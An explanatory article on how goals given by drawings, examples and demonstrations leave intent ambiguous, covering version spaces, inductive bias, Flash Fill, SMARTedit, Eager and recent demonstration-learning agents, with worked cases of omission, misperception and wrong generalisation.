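# Specifying goals by drawings and examples: what they leave ambiguous, and how errors are found and corrected

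## What does it mean to give a goal by drawing or by example?

People can tell a computer or a robot what they want without writing a program. They can describe the result in words, draw it, photograph it, give a few worked examples, or carry out the task once while the machine records them. The *specification* is whatever the person provides, and the *intent* is what they want done, including in situations the specification does not show. The specification covers only a handful of situations, so the rest of the intent has to be inferred. Alan Kay, in his *Foreword* to the 1993 collection *Watch What I Do*, wrote that the machine must divine the intent behind the examples and make "a useful generality" of it.

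Two research fields study this problem. *Programming by example* means inferring a program from *input-output examples*, each of which pairs a concrete input with the result the person wants for it. *Programming by demonstration* means inferring a program from a *demonstration*, a recorded sequence of actions in which the person carries out the task. The older literature uses the two names loosely. Allen Cypher, who edited the 1993 collection, recalls that its contributors first met at a "Programming by Example Workshop" and switched to "demonstration" because newcomers understood it faster. The distinction is still worth keeping. In *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, Douglas Gantenbein compares a demonstration to teaching someone to make a pizza step by step, and an example to showing them a picture of the pizza.

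### From the light pen to the prompt

People gave computers goals by drawing before they did so by example. In *Sketchpad*, his MIT doctoral thesis of January 1963, Ivan Sutherland complained that people had been "writing letters to rather than conferring with our computers", and built a system in which they drew on the display with a light pen. Sketchpad inferred very little. If the pen came near the end of an earlier line, it locked on to that end exactly, but the user had to state most other relations. To make two lines parallel, the user pointed at each and pressed a button. The condition then appeared on the drawing, where the user could erase it. David Canfield Smith's *Pygmalion* (1975) described a visual programming system that owed a good deal to Sketchpad. Its users defined a function by working out one case on the screen. In a later chapter on the system, Smith remarks in passing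 that "choosing good examples is an art", and shows how to define the factorial function (6 × 5 × 4 and so on down to 1) by picking the number 6 and dragging values between icons while Pygmalion records each step. Pygmalion did not infer missing steps either, so the programmer had to add a test for 1, which 6 did not need but a later input would.

*Watch What I Do* describes 18 systems for programming by demonstration. Cypher calls Pygmalion the first, though Kay thinks Teitelman's PILOT was perhaps the earliest attempt at programming by example. The idea reached a mass public with Flash Fill in Excel 2013. When a user types 123-45-6789 beside the entry 123456789, Excel offers to reformat the rest of the column. Current AI models accept several kinds of specification together. Google Cloud's *Design multimodal prompts* explains how to put several images, each with its correct answer, into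 one prompt so that the model returns a city's name without the country. Google's *From idea to app* presents Stitch, a design tool that works from a whiteboard sketch, a screenshot or plain English. Anthropic launched a similar tool, Claude Design, in April 2026. Its users can start from text, documents or images, including a sketch of what they want (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it* includes the tip "Sketch what you can't describe."

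### One dinner table, specified five ways

That advice assumes that a drawing conveys something words do not. Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, argue for this with the example of a household robot told to put the utensils, the napkin and the plate on a dinner table. The instruction specifies which objects to move, but not where the fork goes relative to the plate or whether the distances matter. The person can add measurements, but soon has to dictate coordinates. A *goal image*, which is a photograph of the desired end state given to a robot as its goal, specifies every position at once. It also specifies incidental details, such as the grain of the wood, the light from the window and a salt cellar left on the table. A *sketch*, a rough freehand drawing given to a system as a specification, falls between words and a goal image because the person draws only the objects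 that matter.

Words *underspecify* the table by leaving open something the host cares about, and the photograph *overspecifies* it by fixing details the host does not care about. Most specifications do some of both, including a worked example or a demonstration in which the host lays one place while the robot watches.

| Form | What the host gives | What it leaves open | What it fixes needlessly |
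|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "Put the plate, the napkin and the cutlery on the table" | Positions, angles, spacing | Little, unless the robot takes the order of the words for the order of work |
| Input-output example | One guest on the near side, no soup: plate in the middle, fork left, knife right | Guests on the far side, soup, a sixth guest | The exact spacing at this one place |
| Demonstration | A recording of the host laying that place | Which movements serve the goal, and when the host would have acted differently | The order of the objects, the path of the hand, the pauses |
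| Sketch | A circle with a stroke on either side | Sizes and distances, which stroke is the fork, whether the host wants a napkin | The accidental slant of a stroke |
| Goal image | A photograph of the finished table | What to do at a different table, and which details matter | Tablecloth, lighting, anything else in the frame |

Demonstrations give the clearest examples of what goes wrong when a machine follows a specification literally. Cypher describes a macro recorder, a program that replays mouse clicks and keystrokes. The user records dragging the icon of a file called "May Advertisement" onto a backup disk. After the icons have moved, replaying the macro drops "Phone Numbers" into the "Price List" folder instead. The user wanted to back up the file wherever its icon was, but the recording contained only two screen positions.

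A demonstration can also contain too little information to identify the goal. In *Demonstrational Interfaces*, Brad Myers describes a user who wants an action to switch a setting on if it is off, and off if it is on. A single demonstration that starts with the setting off is equally consistent with "always switch it on". The user has to demonstrate again with the setting on to rule that out, and Myers concedes that picking "toggle" from a menu would probably be quicker. The problem is worse when the action depends on a condition that only the user knows. If a host lays a fish knife because there is fish on the menu, the recording includes the knife but not the reason for it.

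### Why examples alone never pick out the rule

Suppose the host's one example has a guest on the near side of the table, with the fork on the guest's left, which is also the side nearer the window. "Put the fork on the diner's left" fits the example, and so does "put the fork on the side nearer the window". For a guest sitting opposite, the two rules put the fork on different sides of the plate. Ten more examples from the near side would not distinguish the two rules. One example from the far side would eliminate the window rule, but many other rules would still fit, such as "on the diner's left, unless there are more than six guests".

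What the robot does next depends on two things besides the examples. The first is its *hypothesis space*, the set of rules it can consider. If the robot has no concept of a diner, that set doesn't include the rule the host meant, and the robot can't learn it however many examples it gets. The second is its *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples, whether a designer wrote that preference in or training produced it.

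Every system needs such a bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves this by counting. Suppose a rule assigns one of $k$ possible outputs to each of $n$ possible inputs, and the person has given the right output for $m$ of the inputs. Each of the other $n-m$ inputs could have any of the $k$ outputs, so $k^{n-m}$ rules fit the examples. For any new input, each possible answer is given by exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these rules, because fixing that answer leaves $n-m-1$ inputs free. The examples eliminate many rules, but without a bias among the rules that remain, they don't make any answer to the new input more likely than any other.

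Their worked case uses the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 the way a clock wraps round at 12. The examples are 4 → 4, 8 → 8 and 11 → 11. What should 0 give? About 288 quintillion rules fit, and each of the 19 possible answers has about 15 quintillion of them behind it. Nearly everyone will say 0, on the rule "return the input". But the rule

$$x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits just as well, since the product vanishes at all three examples, and it turns 0 into 9.

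Shrinking the hypothesis space produces an answer, but different ways of shrinking it produce different answers. A system that considers every polynomial up to the third degree starts with 130,321 rules and has 19 left after the examples, one for each possible answer. If it considers only the 361 straight-line rules $a_1x + a_0$, just one fits the examples, and it gives 0. If it considers only the 361 rules of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, just one fits, and it gives 9. Ebtekar and colleagues deliberately built this last family from the rival rule, and their point is that nothing in the three examples makes it a worse choice than the straight-line rules.

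One reply is to trust whatever bias has worked before, but we have to learn which biases work from a finite number of cases, so the same count applies. Another is to prefer the simplest rule. Ebtekar and colleagues have some sympathy with this, but if a simple rule is one with a short description, simplicity depends on the language of the description. The window rule is the simple one for a robot whose basic vocabulary includes windows but not diners.

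Learning from examples can still work. The count gives every conceivable rule equal weight, but people don't lay tables by random rules. The count does imply that when a machine gets a new case right, it does so partly because its bias matches the person's intent. That match is imperfect even between people. Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012), in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, studied online forums where spreadsheet users ask experts for help. Most requests consisted only of one or more input-output examples, and users and experts often needed several rounds of messages, over days, to settle what the user wanted.

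### Where intent goes missing

Myers distinguishes systems that make inferences from systems that do not. Bugs aside, a system that makes no inferences does the right thing whenever its user makes no mistake, while one that infers can go wrong even if the user makes none. Drawings and photographs add a third source of error, because the machine has to work out what is on the page before it can infer anything from it.

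An *omission* is something the person leaves out. For example, the host forgets to draw the napkin, so the table has no napkins. Better software would not have added the napkin to the drawing.

The system can misperceive what the person gives it. For example, the host draws a fork with stubby tines and the robot identifies it as a spoon. Such *misperception* is a constant risk with freehand drawings but rarely occurs with typed examples, because the program receives 123-45-6789 exactly as the user typed it.

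A system can also take in everything correctly but infer the wrong rule from it, which is *wrong generalisation*. Gantenbein quotes Sumit Gulwani, the researcher behind Flash Fill, on a case where a user wants to turn "Rick Rashid" into "Rashid, R." and types that as the example. The final R could come from Rick or from Rashid. A program that takes it from the surname gets this row right but then turns "Alan Kay" into "Kay, K." It has inferred an *unintended rule*, one that fits the examples but is not the one the user had in mind.

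Overspecification causes errors here too. If the robot recognises the forgotten salt cellar in the photograph and puts one on every table, it has correctly identified what was in the photograph but misjudged which parts the host meant it to copy.

The borders are not sharp, but one test is whether a competent person with the same specification would have had to ask. This is fairer than treating every wrong generalisation as the user's omission, which one could always do because any finite set of examples omits nearly everything. Hardly anyone would need to ask where the R comes from, so "Kay, K." is the program's error. A host who wants the forks on the right, against custom, but never shows or says so, has left something out.

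Misperception and wrong generalisation are hard to tell apart when a machine represents less than the person sees. Cypher imagines a user who selects the words "Re: meeting next week" in a memo. The user sees a subject line, but a word processor with no concept of a subject line may record "characters 34 through 54", which is accurate but useless on the next memo. This is best counted as wrong generalisation, since the program identified every character correctly but its hypothesis space did not include the intended rule.

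People often cannot tell from the finished result which of the three has happened. A host who returns to find a spoon to the left of every plate and no forks may have drawn a spoon by mistake, or drawn a fork that the robot misread. Or the example place may have been laid for soup, and the robot used the same setting for every meal.

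## Why do many different programs fit the same few examples?

Typed examples leave nothing to misread, which makes them the easiest place to study wrong generalisation on its own. The basic notion is the *version space*, the set of rules in the hypothesis space that agree with every example given so far. If $H$ is the hypothesis space and $D$ is the list of examples, each an input $i$ with its wanted output $o$, then

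$$VS_{H,D} = \{\,h \in H : h(i) = o \text{ for every } (i,o) \in D\,\}.$$

Each new example adds a condition, so it can remove rules from the version space but never add any. Mitchell introduced version spaces in 1982 for rules that output only yes or no. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues extended them to rules that can output anything, such as an edited text, in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (2001).

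*Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (Kudasov, 2026) uses a language small enough to work through by hand. Its programs are built from a variable $x$, the numbers 0 and 1, addition and multiplication, so each is equivalent to a polynomial with non-negative whole-number coefficients. Suppose the user wants 2 to become 4. Exactly four such polynomials fit: $4$, $x+2$, $2x$ and $x^2$. If the user adds that 3 should become 9, only $x^2$ is left, because the other three give 4, 5 and 6. Two examples are enough here because the language can express so little. If it also had subtraction, infinitely many polynomials would fit both examples.

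### Building a large version space out of small ones

Useful languages are much richer than this, and a system can't list their programs one by one. Lau and colleagues faced this problem in SMARTedit, a text editor in which the user does one round of a repetitive edit and the system infers a program for the rest. This is programming by demonstration, but SMARTedit compares the text and the cursor before and after each action and ignores the keystrokes, so every action serves as an input-output example.

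In *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit*, Lau, Wolfman and colleagues describe a user who wants to delete all the comments from the source of a web page. Each comment opens with a less-than sign, an exclamation mark and two hyphens. The user first moves the cursor 19 characters along the line, to a point between the word "sample" and the first comment. That movement fits "go to column 19", "move 19 characters forward", "go to just after the next *sample*" (or *ample*, or *le*) and "go to just before the next less-than sign", among others. It doesn't fit "go to just after the next *e*", because the cursor passed an *e* in the word "some" on the way.

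The second comment is in a different column and follows the word "comments", which eliminates every rule about columns or the preceding word. The four remaining rules look for the first one, two, three or all four characters of the opening mark. They give different results only if another less-than sign comes before the next comment, as it would if the page had a heading there.

SMARTedit keeps track of all this with a *version space algebra*, a way of composing large version spaces from small ones:

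1. An *atomic* space holds one simple kind of rule, such as "go to row $C$" for any whole number $C$, or "move $C$ rows down". When the cursor goes from the start of row 5 to the start of row 6, the first of these spaces shrinks to "go to row 6" and the second to "move one row down".
2. A *union* pools spaces whose rules do the same job. The union of the two spaces above now holds two rules for choosing a row. A similar union for columns holds "go to column 1" and "stay in the same column".
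3. A *join* combines a rule from one space with a rule from another. Joining rows and columns gives four complete movements, including "go to the start of line 6" and "go to the start of the next line".

A whole program is also a join, which combines the spaces of possible actions for each step. If 50 movements fit the first step of the user's demonstration and 50 deletions fit the second, 2,500 two-step programs fit the demonstration.

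The algebra saves memory because SMARTedit stores the parts of a join separately and forms combinations only when it needs them. Lau and colleagues show that a join takes only as much storage as its parts added together, plus a constant, although the number of combinations is the product of the number of rules in each part. This works only for an *independent* join, in which any rule that fits on one side can go with any rule that fits on the other. Editing actions are not quite independent, since pasting makes no sense before something has been cut or copied. A designer can treat the join as independent anyway and accept a few impossible programs in the version space.

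Some atomic spaces need very little memory. If both the less-than sign and the full opening mark work as search strings, every string between them also works, so SMARTedit stores only the shortest and the longest.

### How the counts multiply in Flash Fill

Gulwani's *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* describes the prototype that preceded Flash Fill and the language it writes programs in. A program builds the output from pieces that are either fixed text or copied from the input, and it can repeat pieces in a loop. A top-level conditional lets the program build the output differently for inputs in different formats.

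To copy part of the input, the program needs a start position and an end position. It can define each one by counting characters from one end of the input or by describing the text on each side, as in "the second position with a hyphen before it and a digit after it". These descriptions use a fixed set of patterns, such as a run of digits, a run of capitals, a slash or the beginning of the text.

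In one of Gulwani's cases, a user wanted to extract the quantity from a column of stock entries. The table lists five ways to define where the quantity starts and three ways to define where it ends, out of the many that the language allows, and shows which ones still fit after each row.

| Entry and wanted output | Start rules that still fit | End rules that still fit | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
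| BTR KRNL WK CORN 15Z → 15Z | After 17 characters; 3 characters from the end; after the fourth space; after the last space; before the first number | After 20 characters; at the end; after the last letter | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ → 3.6 OZ | After 17 characters; after the fourth space; before the first number | At the end; after the last letter | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| CHORE BOY HD SC SPNG 1 PK → 1 PK | Before the first number | At the end; after the last letter | 1 × 2 = 2 |

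The second row doesn't rule out two bad rules, because its quantity happens to start at the same character position as in the first row and also follows the fourth space. The last two programs would give different results on an entry that ended in a digit or a full stop.

The lists are longer in the real language. If 20 expressions fit the start of a stretch and 20 fit its end, 400 programs copy the right stretch, and the system represents them by storing 40 expressions.

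The number of possible programs multiplies again when the output has several pieces. Suppose the user turns "(425)-706-7709" into "425-706-7709". The program might copy "425" and then "-706-7709", or it might copy the three numbers separately and add the hyphens itself. The user needs the second approach because another row reads "510.220.5586" and has no hyphens to copy. If there are 400 ways to copy each number, this approach alone allows 400 × 400 × 400 programs, or 64 million.

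The output has 12 characters, so there are 2,048 ways to cut it into consecutive pieces. Many of these cuts share pieces, so there are only 78 distinct pieces. Gulwani's algorithm finds the expressions for each piece only once and attaches them to a graph. The graph has a point for each of the 13 places where a cut could fall, counting the two ends, and a link for each piece. Every route from the first point to the last is one way of assembling the output.

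In systems of this kind, a user's examples can fit, for example, $10^{30}$ programs, according to Mayer, Soares and colleagues in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*. In an extension of the prototype that also looks up values in tables, Gulwani and colleagues found that a structure of about 600 symbols typically represented $10^{20}$ expressions. Le, Raza and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, mention sets of up to $10^{50}$ programs. These counts are large partly because the same thing can be written in many ways, so they overstate the uncertainty about the output.

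Adding examples reduces the number of programs that fit, but it can enlarge the structure that stores those programs. To find the programs that fit two examples, the algorithm pairs each point in one example's graph with each point in the other's, so two graphs of 13 points can produce one of 169 points. In *Tunneling Through the Hill*, Chen, Ji and colleagues call this growth a crucial weakness of version space algebra when a system has to process many examples.

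### Three programs for one telephone number

Gulwani describes a case from the Excel help forums in which a user wanted to extract telephone numbers from untidy rows of text and a human expert wrote the programs. The user's first few examples all resembled the first row below. The expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first closing bracket. When that failed on another row, the expert wrote a second program that found the first hyphen and took the three characters before it and the eight after it. The third program looked for the first stretch of text with the shape ???-???-????, where each question mark stands for any character.

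| Row (beginning) | First program | Second program | Third program |
|---|---|---|---|
| John DOE 3 Data [TS]865-000-0000 | 865-000-0000 | 865-000-0000 | 865-000-0000 |
| A FF MARILYN 30'S 865-000-0030 | Nothing | 865-000-0030 | 865-000-0030 |
| A GEDA-MARY 100MG 865-001-0020 | Nothing | EDA-MARY 100 | 865-001-0020 |

Each program was correct on every row the expert had seen when writing it. The first two failed because of a missing bracket and a hyphen in a name, which nobody had thought worth mentioning. The expert might have guessed at once that the user wanted anything shaped like a telephone number, and a good deal of progress in this field has come from building that sort of guess into software. Gulwani instead concludes that users can't be expected to pick representative examples at the start, so the system has to work in rounds.

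### Different programs, same spreadsheet

The exchange ended with the third program but did not establish what the user meant. Gulwani points out that the expert could have required digits in place of the question marks, or a number beginning with 865. All three versions could give the same results on every row the user had. Programs are *observationally equivalent* on a set of inputs if they return the same output for each of those inputs, even if they differ on others.

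A customer from another area code would show that the version requiring 865 is wrong. A part code such as ABX-QRS-1234 before the telephone number would do the same for the version that accepts any character. The user's spreadsheet contained no *distinguishing inputs* like these, on which two rules that fit the examples give different results.

This ambiguity hardly matters to the user of a single spreadsheet. Gulwani argues that a system doesn't need to narrow the version space to one program, only to a set of programs that agree on the rows in the sheet. Flash Fill suits this use because, according to Le and colleagues, its intended users care about the results on a small number of rows and not about the program. The argument is much weaker for a program that someone saves and runs on next month's data, because the programs agreed only on this month's.

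After the second comment in the web page, SMARTedit predicted the next cursor movement with 100% probability, although four rules were still in its version space. Lau and colleagues calculate that probability by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that lead to the same result. The figure therefore means that the remaining rules all produce the same next step, but they may still produce different steps after that.

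Many current systems also use observational equivalence to shorten the search, keeping only one program for each distinct set of outputs on the example inputs. In his small arithmetic language, Kudasov counts several thousand expressions up to three levels deep, but they produce only a few dozen such sets. Many of the duplicates can be dropped safely because they are the same function, as $x \times x$ and $x \times (x \times 1)$ are. But programs that differ on other inputs can also match on the examples. If the sole example is 2 → 4, then $4$, $x+2$, $2x$ and $x^2$ all give the same output, and the search keeps whichever it builds first.

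### Expressive languages need more examples

A system needs a language rich enough for the tasks people bring to it, and it needs to learn from very few examples. Lau and colleagues call these two aims "directly in conflict". Their 2001 article quotes a standard result of learning theory that puts numbers on the conflict. Suppose that the examples and all later inputs come at random from the same source, and that the hypothesis space contains the right rule. If the number of examples $m$ satisfies

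$$m > \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule left in the version space is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Here $|H|$ is the number of rules in the hypothesis space. For a million rules, an error of at most 10% and a confidence of 95%, the formula asks for 169 examples. For a million million rules it asks for 307.

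The number of examples needed thus grows slowly compared with the size of the language, but even the smaller figure is far too high for an editor whose test users did not want to demonstrate more than one or two rounds. The formula covers the worst case, in which the system might return any rule that fits the examples. Real systems need far fewer examples because their designers tailor the hypothesis space and the inductive bias to the tasks.

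Flash Fill's language allows conditionals, such as "if the input has this form, do one thing, otherwise do another". Without some restraint, the system could give each example its own branch, which would fit all the examples but not generalise to new inputs. Gulwani's algorithm therefore starts with each example in a separate group and keeps merging groups as long as a single recipe fits all the examples in the merged group. It then looks for conditions that distinguish the final groups.

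Restricting the language is not always safer. Gulwani observes that if the language is too limited, the only rule that fits the examples may be very complicated, even though a richer language could express a simple one.

In the standard version of SMARTedit, the user presses a button before and after each round of the task. Lau and colleagues also built a version in which the user presses it only at the beginning. This version has to consider programs of every possible length, because nothing marks where one round stops and the next starts. It saves the user some clicks, but the larger version space may take more examples to narrow down.

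Lau and colleagues measured how many examples SMARTedit needed to learn each of 30 repetitive editing tasks. They trained it on the first round of a task and ran the resulting program on all the remaining rounds. If the program made any mistake, they added the next round to the training and tried again, until it made none. Nine tasks needed one round of training, nine needed two, four needed three, and the other eight needed between four and nineteen.

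The test is strict, since a single wrong result anywhere in the file counts as failure. It also depends heavily on the order of the rounds. In the worst task, reformatting an array of numbers, the program SMARTedit learned from two rounds worked on the next sixteen. The nineteenth round crossed a line break in the array, where two rules that had always given the same results gave different ones. Lau and colleagues calculate that three examples would have been enough if that round had come early.

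In some of the shorter files, training left little to automate, with one task using six of its seven rounds for training. One of the researchers, an experienced SMARTedit user, gave all the demonstrations, so the figures do not reflect the mistakes and inconsistencies of beginners.

Gulwani tested the Flash Fill prototype on more than 100 tasks from help forums and the Excel product team, and counted the rounds of interaction each task took. In each round, the system filled in the column and the user corrected a cell if something was wrong. Most tasks took one round when the user began with an example of each input format, and there were usually one to three formats. No task took more than four rounds or ten examples. The later version with table lookup needed at most three examples for each of about 50 tasks, and Gulwani and colleagues report that one was enough for 70% of them.

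These results are not directly comparable with SMARTedit's, although they look better, because the two tests measured different things. Gulwani's users could choose informative examples, while SMARTedit had to take the rounds in the order of the file. Gulwani also reports that the prototype never failed on a task its language could express, and counts the tasks the language could not express separately.

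### When no program fits

A version space *collapses* when it becomes empty because no rule in the hypothesis space agrees with all the examples. Version spaces within a union often collapse harmlessly. When the user moves the cursor in SMARTedit, for example, the spaces for inserting and deleting text become empty for that step, but the space for movements still contains rules. If the whole version space collapses, the system cannot suggest anything.

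One cause is a mistake in an example. In a plain version space, a single wrong example removes the intended rule, and no number of correct examples can restore it. Lau and colleagues suggest giving contradicted rules a very small probability instead of deleting them, but they leave the details to future work. SMARTedit tolerates a typing error that the user corrects before finishing the action, because it uses only the text before and after the action. It has less protection against a user accepting a wrong prediction, which then counts as an example. Participants in a small trial said the system's main failing was that they could not undo several steps.

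Gulwani's prototype can sometimes find the mistake. One user gave these three examples:

| First name and surname | Output typed by the user |
|---|---|
| Otis Daniels | Otis, D. |
| Kimberly Jones | Kimberley, J. |
| Mary Leslie | Mary, L. |

No single rule produces all three outputs, because of the extra "e" in "Kimberley". The algorithm puts that example in its own group and looks for a condition that separates it from the other two, but finds none because all three inputs are two capitalised words. It then sets that example aside, learns the rule from the other two and asks whether the user meant "Kimberly, J."

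The check works here because the three names look so alike. If the misspelt name had been the only one with a middle initial, the algorithm could have found a condition that separated it from the others. It would then have treated the mistake as a rule for people with middle initials, and the user would have seen no warning.

The other cause of collapse is that the language can't express what the user wants. Most of the tasks that Gulwani's prototype couldn't do, such as turning a date into a day of the week, required some knowledge of what the text meant. Even then, the version space may not collapse at once. If the user types "Tuesday" beside the first date, a program that always prints "Tuesday" fits. Only a second date in the same format that falls on a different day would reveal the problem.

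Sometimes a program gives the right result for every row by following a different rule from the one the user intended. Gulwani's colleague Ben Zorn had a list of web pages with the number of visits to each, and wanted to keep the count for every page in a folder called "pictures" and put 0 beside the rest. The prototype's language had no term for the word "pictures", so it could not express Zorn's rule, yet the results were correct. The program counted the slashes in each address. Every page in the pictures folder had six, and no other page did. A picture page stored one folder higher would have had five, and the program would have put a 0 beside it.

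## What does a demonstration leave open about the demonstrator's aim?

Zorn gave the program only inputs and results. A demonstration also includes the steps in between, which make the person's aim easier to infer but raise new questions, such as why the person chose this file and not another, which actions belonged to the task, and whether the steps mattered or only their result. Some of these ambiguities are harmless because every interpretation leads to the same behaviour wherever the program will run. Others go unnoticed until something in the program's surroundings changes.

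Cypher's *Eager* describes an early system that had to deal with these problems. The program, also called Eager, watches what a user does in HyperCard, a Macintosh application that stores information on stacks of cards, and looks for repetition. Suppose the user is copying the subject lines of a stack of messages into a numbered list. When the user reaches the third message, an icon appears, and Eager highlights in green what it expects the user to select next. Eager never asks the user a question. An action that matches the prediction counts as confirmation, and if the user does something else, Eager revises its program. Once the predictions look right, the user clicks the icon and Eager finishes the list.

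### Literal values and relative descriptions

When a user opens a newly created file called expenses.doc, the action fits both "open the file named expenses.doc" and "open the most recently created file", as Lau and colleagues point out. In a drawing program, changing the width of a line from 2 to 4 might mean "make it 4" or "double it". Potter and Maulsby's *A Test Suite for Programming by Demonstration* includes a task in which the user copies icons into the last folder inside "Travels", which is called "Recent". Choosing the folder by name or by position gives the same result until somebody adds another folder after it.

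Drawing adds to the possible interpretations of a demonstration. In *Characterizing PBD Systems* (PBD stands for programming by demonstration), Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby describe a user who draws an arch inside a square 120 pixels wide. The last pillar is 40 pixels wide and 120 high. The user could have meant its width to be 40 pixels, a third of its own height, a third of the square's width, the width of the first pillar, the width of whatever the user drew two commands earlier, or a third of the first pillar's height. The paper suggests rules of thumb for choosing, such as preferring simple proportions and relationships within a single object. These rules select "a third of its own height".

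That choice would fail Potter and Maulsby's version of the task, in which the width of the pillars must be proportional to the width of the box. The rule of thumb would give the correct width in a square box, but in a box 240 pixels wide and 120 high, it would make the pillars 40 pixels wide instead of 80.

SmallStar, a system for the Star workstation, left such decisions to the user, who picked a description of each object from a list. Eager instead compares successive rounds. In the message example, the user selects the second and third words of one subject line and the second to fifth words of the next. HyperCard also reports that the lines have three and five words, so Eager can infer "from the second word to the last". For screen positions, Eager treats 50, 72, 91 as steps of 20 with an error of up to 2. This tolerance is based on a guess that the user's small deviations are accidents.

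Current AI agents that operate a computer must also decide whether a demonstrated value is fixed or can vary. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, give the example of a recording in which someone types "36" into a font-size box. The 36 may be part of the procedure or just this slide's value. Li, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *ALLOY*, present a browser tool that at first keeps every value as demonstrated. When the user later asks for something new, such as the same research on a Huawei phone instead of an iPhone, a language model replaces the phone's brand and model with placeholders and fills in the new ones. OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the documentation for a tool that records tasks on a Mac, advises users to say before they start which inputs might vary. These tools still can't tell from one recording which values are fixed, so they rely on the user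 to tell them in words.

### Actions that have nothing to do with the task

*Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) describes Sheepdog, an IBM system that learned to repair network settings on Windows laptops from recordings of experts doing it. Early versions treated everything the user did as part of the task, so they failed if, for example, an instant message popped up in the middle. A colleague watching would know that dismissing the message is not part of configuring the network, but the recording does not distinguish that click from the others.

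Cypher and colleagues borrow the term *felicity conditions* from research on teaching to describe what a good demonstration should do. It should contain no extraneous actions or mistakes, do things consistently, and show all the work. People break the last condition without noticing. For example, a user who wants a program that makes text bold and italic may demonstrate it on text that is already bold. The recording will then contain only the command for italics, so the program will give the intended result only when the text is already bold.

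SMARTedit removes some of the noise by comparing states, so if the cursor overshoots and comes back, only its final position counts. Comparing states can't filter out a completed action that served some other purpose, and such actions are common in ordinary office work. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ShowUI-Aloha*, want agents to learn from recordings of people's normal working days, and note that these recordings don't mark where one task ends and another begins. OpenAI avoids part of the problem by asking users to stop recording before they go on to "unrelated cleanup".

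Filtering also loses information. ALLOY records clicks, typing, text selections, submitted forms and page visits, and discards what looks like noise. It doesn't record what the user reads. If someone rejects a phone because of one complaint in a review, ALLOY records that they opened the page, but not which sentence led them to reject the phone.

### Where a procedure starts, stops and branches

Eager has to find the loop in a continuous stream of actions. When it detects an action similar to an earlier one, it treats the later action as the start of a new round and everything from the earlier action up to that point as the previous round. In an early trial, it sometimes appeared too soon because it had found a meaningless pattern. Cypher then made it wait for two complete rounds, or three if the pattern was very simple.

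Inferring where the task should end is harder, because the user demonstrates only the beginning. Someone who deletes the first few documents in a folder probably wants to empty that folder, but the actions fit "delete every document on the disk" equally well. Cypher admits that the green highlighting doesn't help, since it shows only the next step. Eager therefore stops at the end of the smallest structure that contains the items, such as the current stack of cards. This is sensible when going too far could erase the whole disk, but a user who did want to go further has to continue the task afterward.

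A single demonstration also follows only one branch. An action that breaks the pattern may depend on a condition, or on a personal judgement that no program could make, such as deciding whose names to delete because they are no longer friends. Eager doesn't try to infer either, and detects no repetitive task. Other systems of the period tried to learn branches as they came up. Tinker detected when a new demonstration departed from the existing program and prompted the user for a condition to tell the cases apart. Metamouse, a drawing assistant, added a branch when it couldn't find an object that fitted the expected step, and the user showed it what to do instead. Sheepdog combined recordings made on differently configured laptops and learned to choose its next step based on what was on the screen.

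That works if the reason for the choice is on the screen, but often it isn't. McDaniel observes in *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work* that behaviour can depend on variables in the user's head, which the user may be unaware of or think obvious. Gamut, his system for building games by demonstration, let users make these variables visible. A picture of a spaceship doesn't show its speed, so the user drew an arrow from the ship to where it should go next, and highlighted the arrow while demonstrating the move.

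Systems that learn from demonstrations still handle branches poorly. ALLOY's workflows, for example, cannot yet include conditions, loops or recovery from errors. OpenAI advises users to go back after recording and add "hidden preferences", such as naming conventions and decision points, which is a modern form of McDaniel's hint. Users can also explain their actions as they demonstrate.

### Does the method matter, or only the result?

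HyperCard offered many ways of getting to the same card, and people mixed them. One participant in Cypher's trial first stepped through a stack with the "Next" button and later switched to the "Last" command. Eager treats all such commands as a chain and looks for a pattern in where they lead, so the switch didn't interfere with its search. Seven people attempted three tasks each and completed 17 of the 21 correctly. Eager found the pattern in all 17.

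Ignoring the route was right for navigation, but it would be a mistake in some other tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which the user edits a file in a scratch folder, copies it into a folder tracked by the version-control program Git, and then records the change there. An agent that had not seen the demonstration edited the file but skipped the copying. It then kept trying to record a change, though nothing in the tracked folder had changed. *UI-Mate* (2026), which turns one recording into a workflow that the user can edit, is meant for such cases, where the model does not know an office's conventions or the order of steps it requires.

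A recording also puts steps in an order the user didn't intend, because a person has to do them one at a time. In ALLOY's main example, the user looks up a phone's specifications and then its reviews. ALLOY makes the second step wait for the first, and the user has to rearrange the workflow so that both can run at once. According to Li and colleagues, no level of detail suits every task. A workflow that keeps every click may break when a website changes its layout, while one that keeps only "buy the item within budget" may drop constraints that the user considers essential.

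### When the learner has a different body

For a robot, even "do the same thing" is ambiguous. If a person reaches across a table to put down a fork, a robot with a shorter arm could match the angle of the elbow, the path of the hand or the final position of the fork, but it generally can't match all three. Roboticists call this the *correspondence problem*. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) describes a common way around it. The teacher drives the robot by remote control or moves its arm by hand, so that the recording contains only movements the robot can make. The recording still doesn't show which of those movements served the goal.

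Computer agents have a mild version of the problem. In the experiments by Xing and colleagues, the demonstrations are clicks and keystrokes in Google Slides, but the agent edits the slides by sending commands directly to the software. To add a text box, the demonstrator presses Alt and the slash key, types "Text box", then presses the down arrow and Enter. A flat list of these four steps gave the agent little indication of their purpose, and it sometimes reproduced them wrongly. It succeeded consistently when the same steps were grouped under the heading "Open text box tool", with notes on the expected state and the values that could vary.

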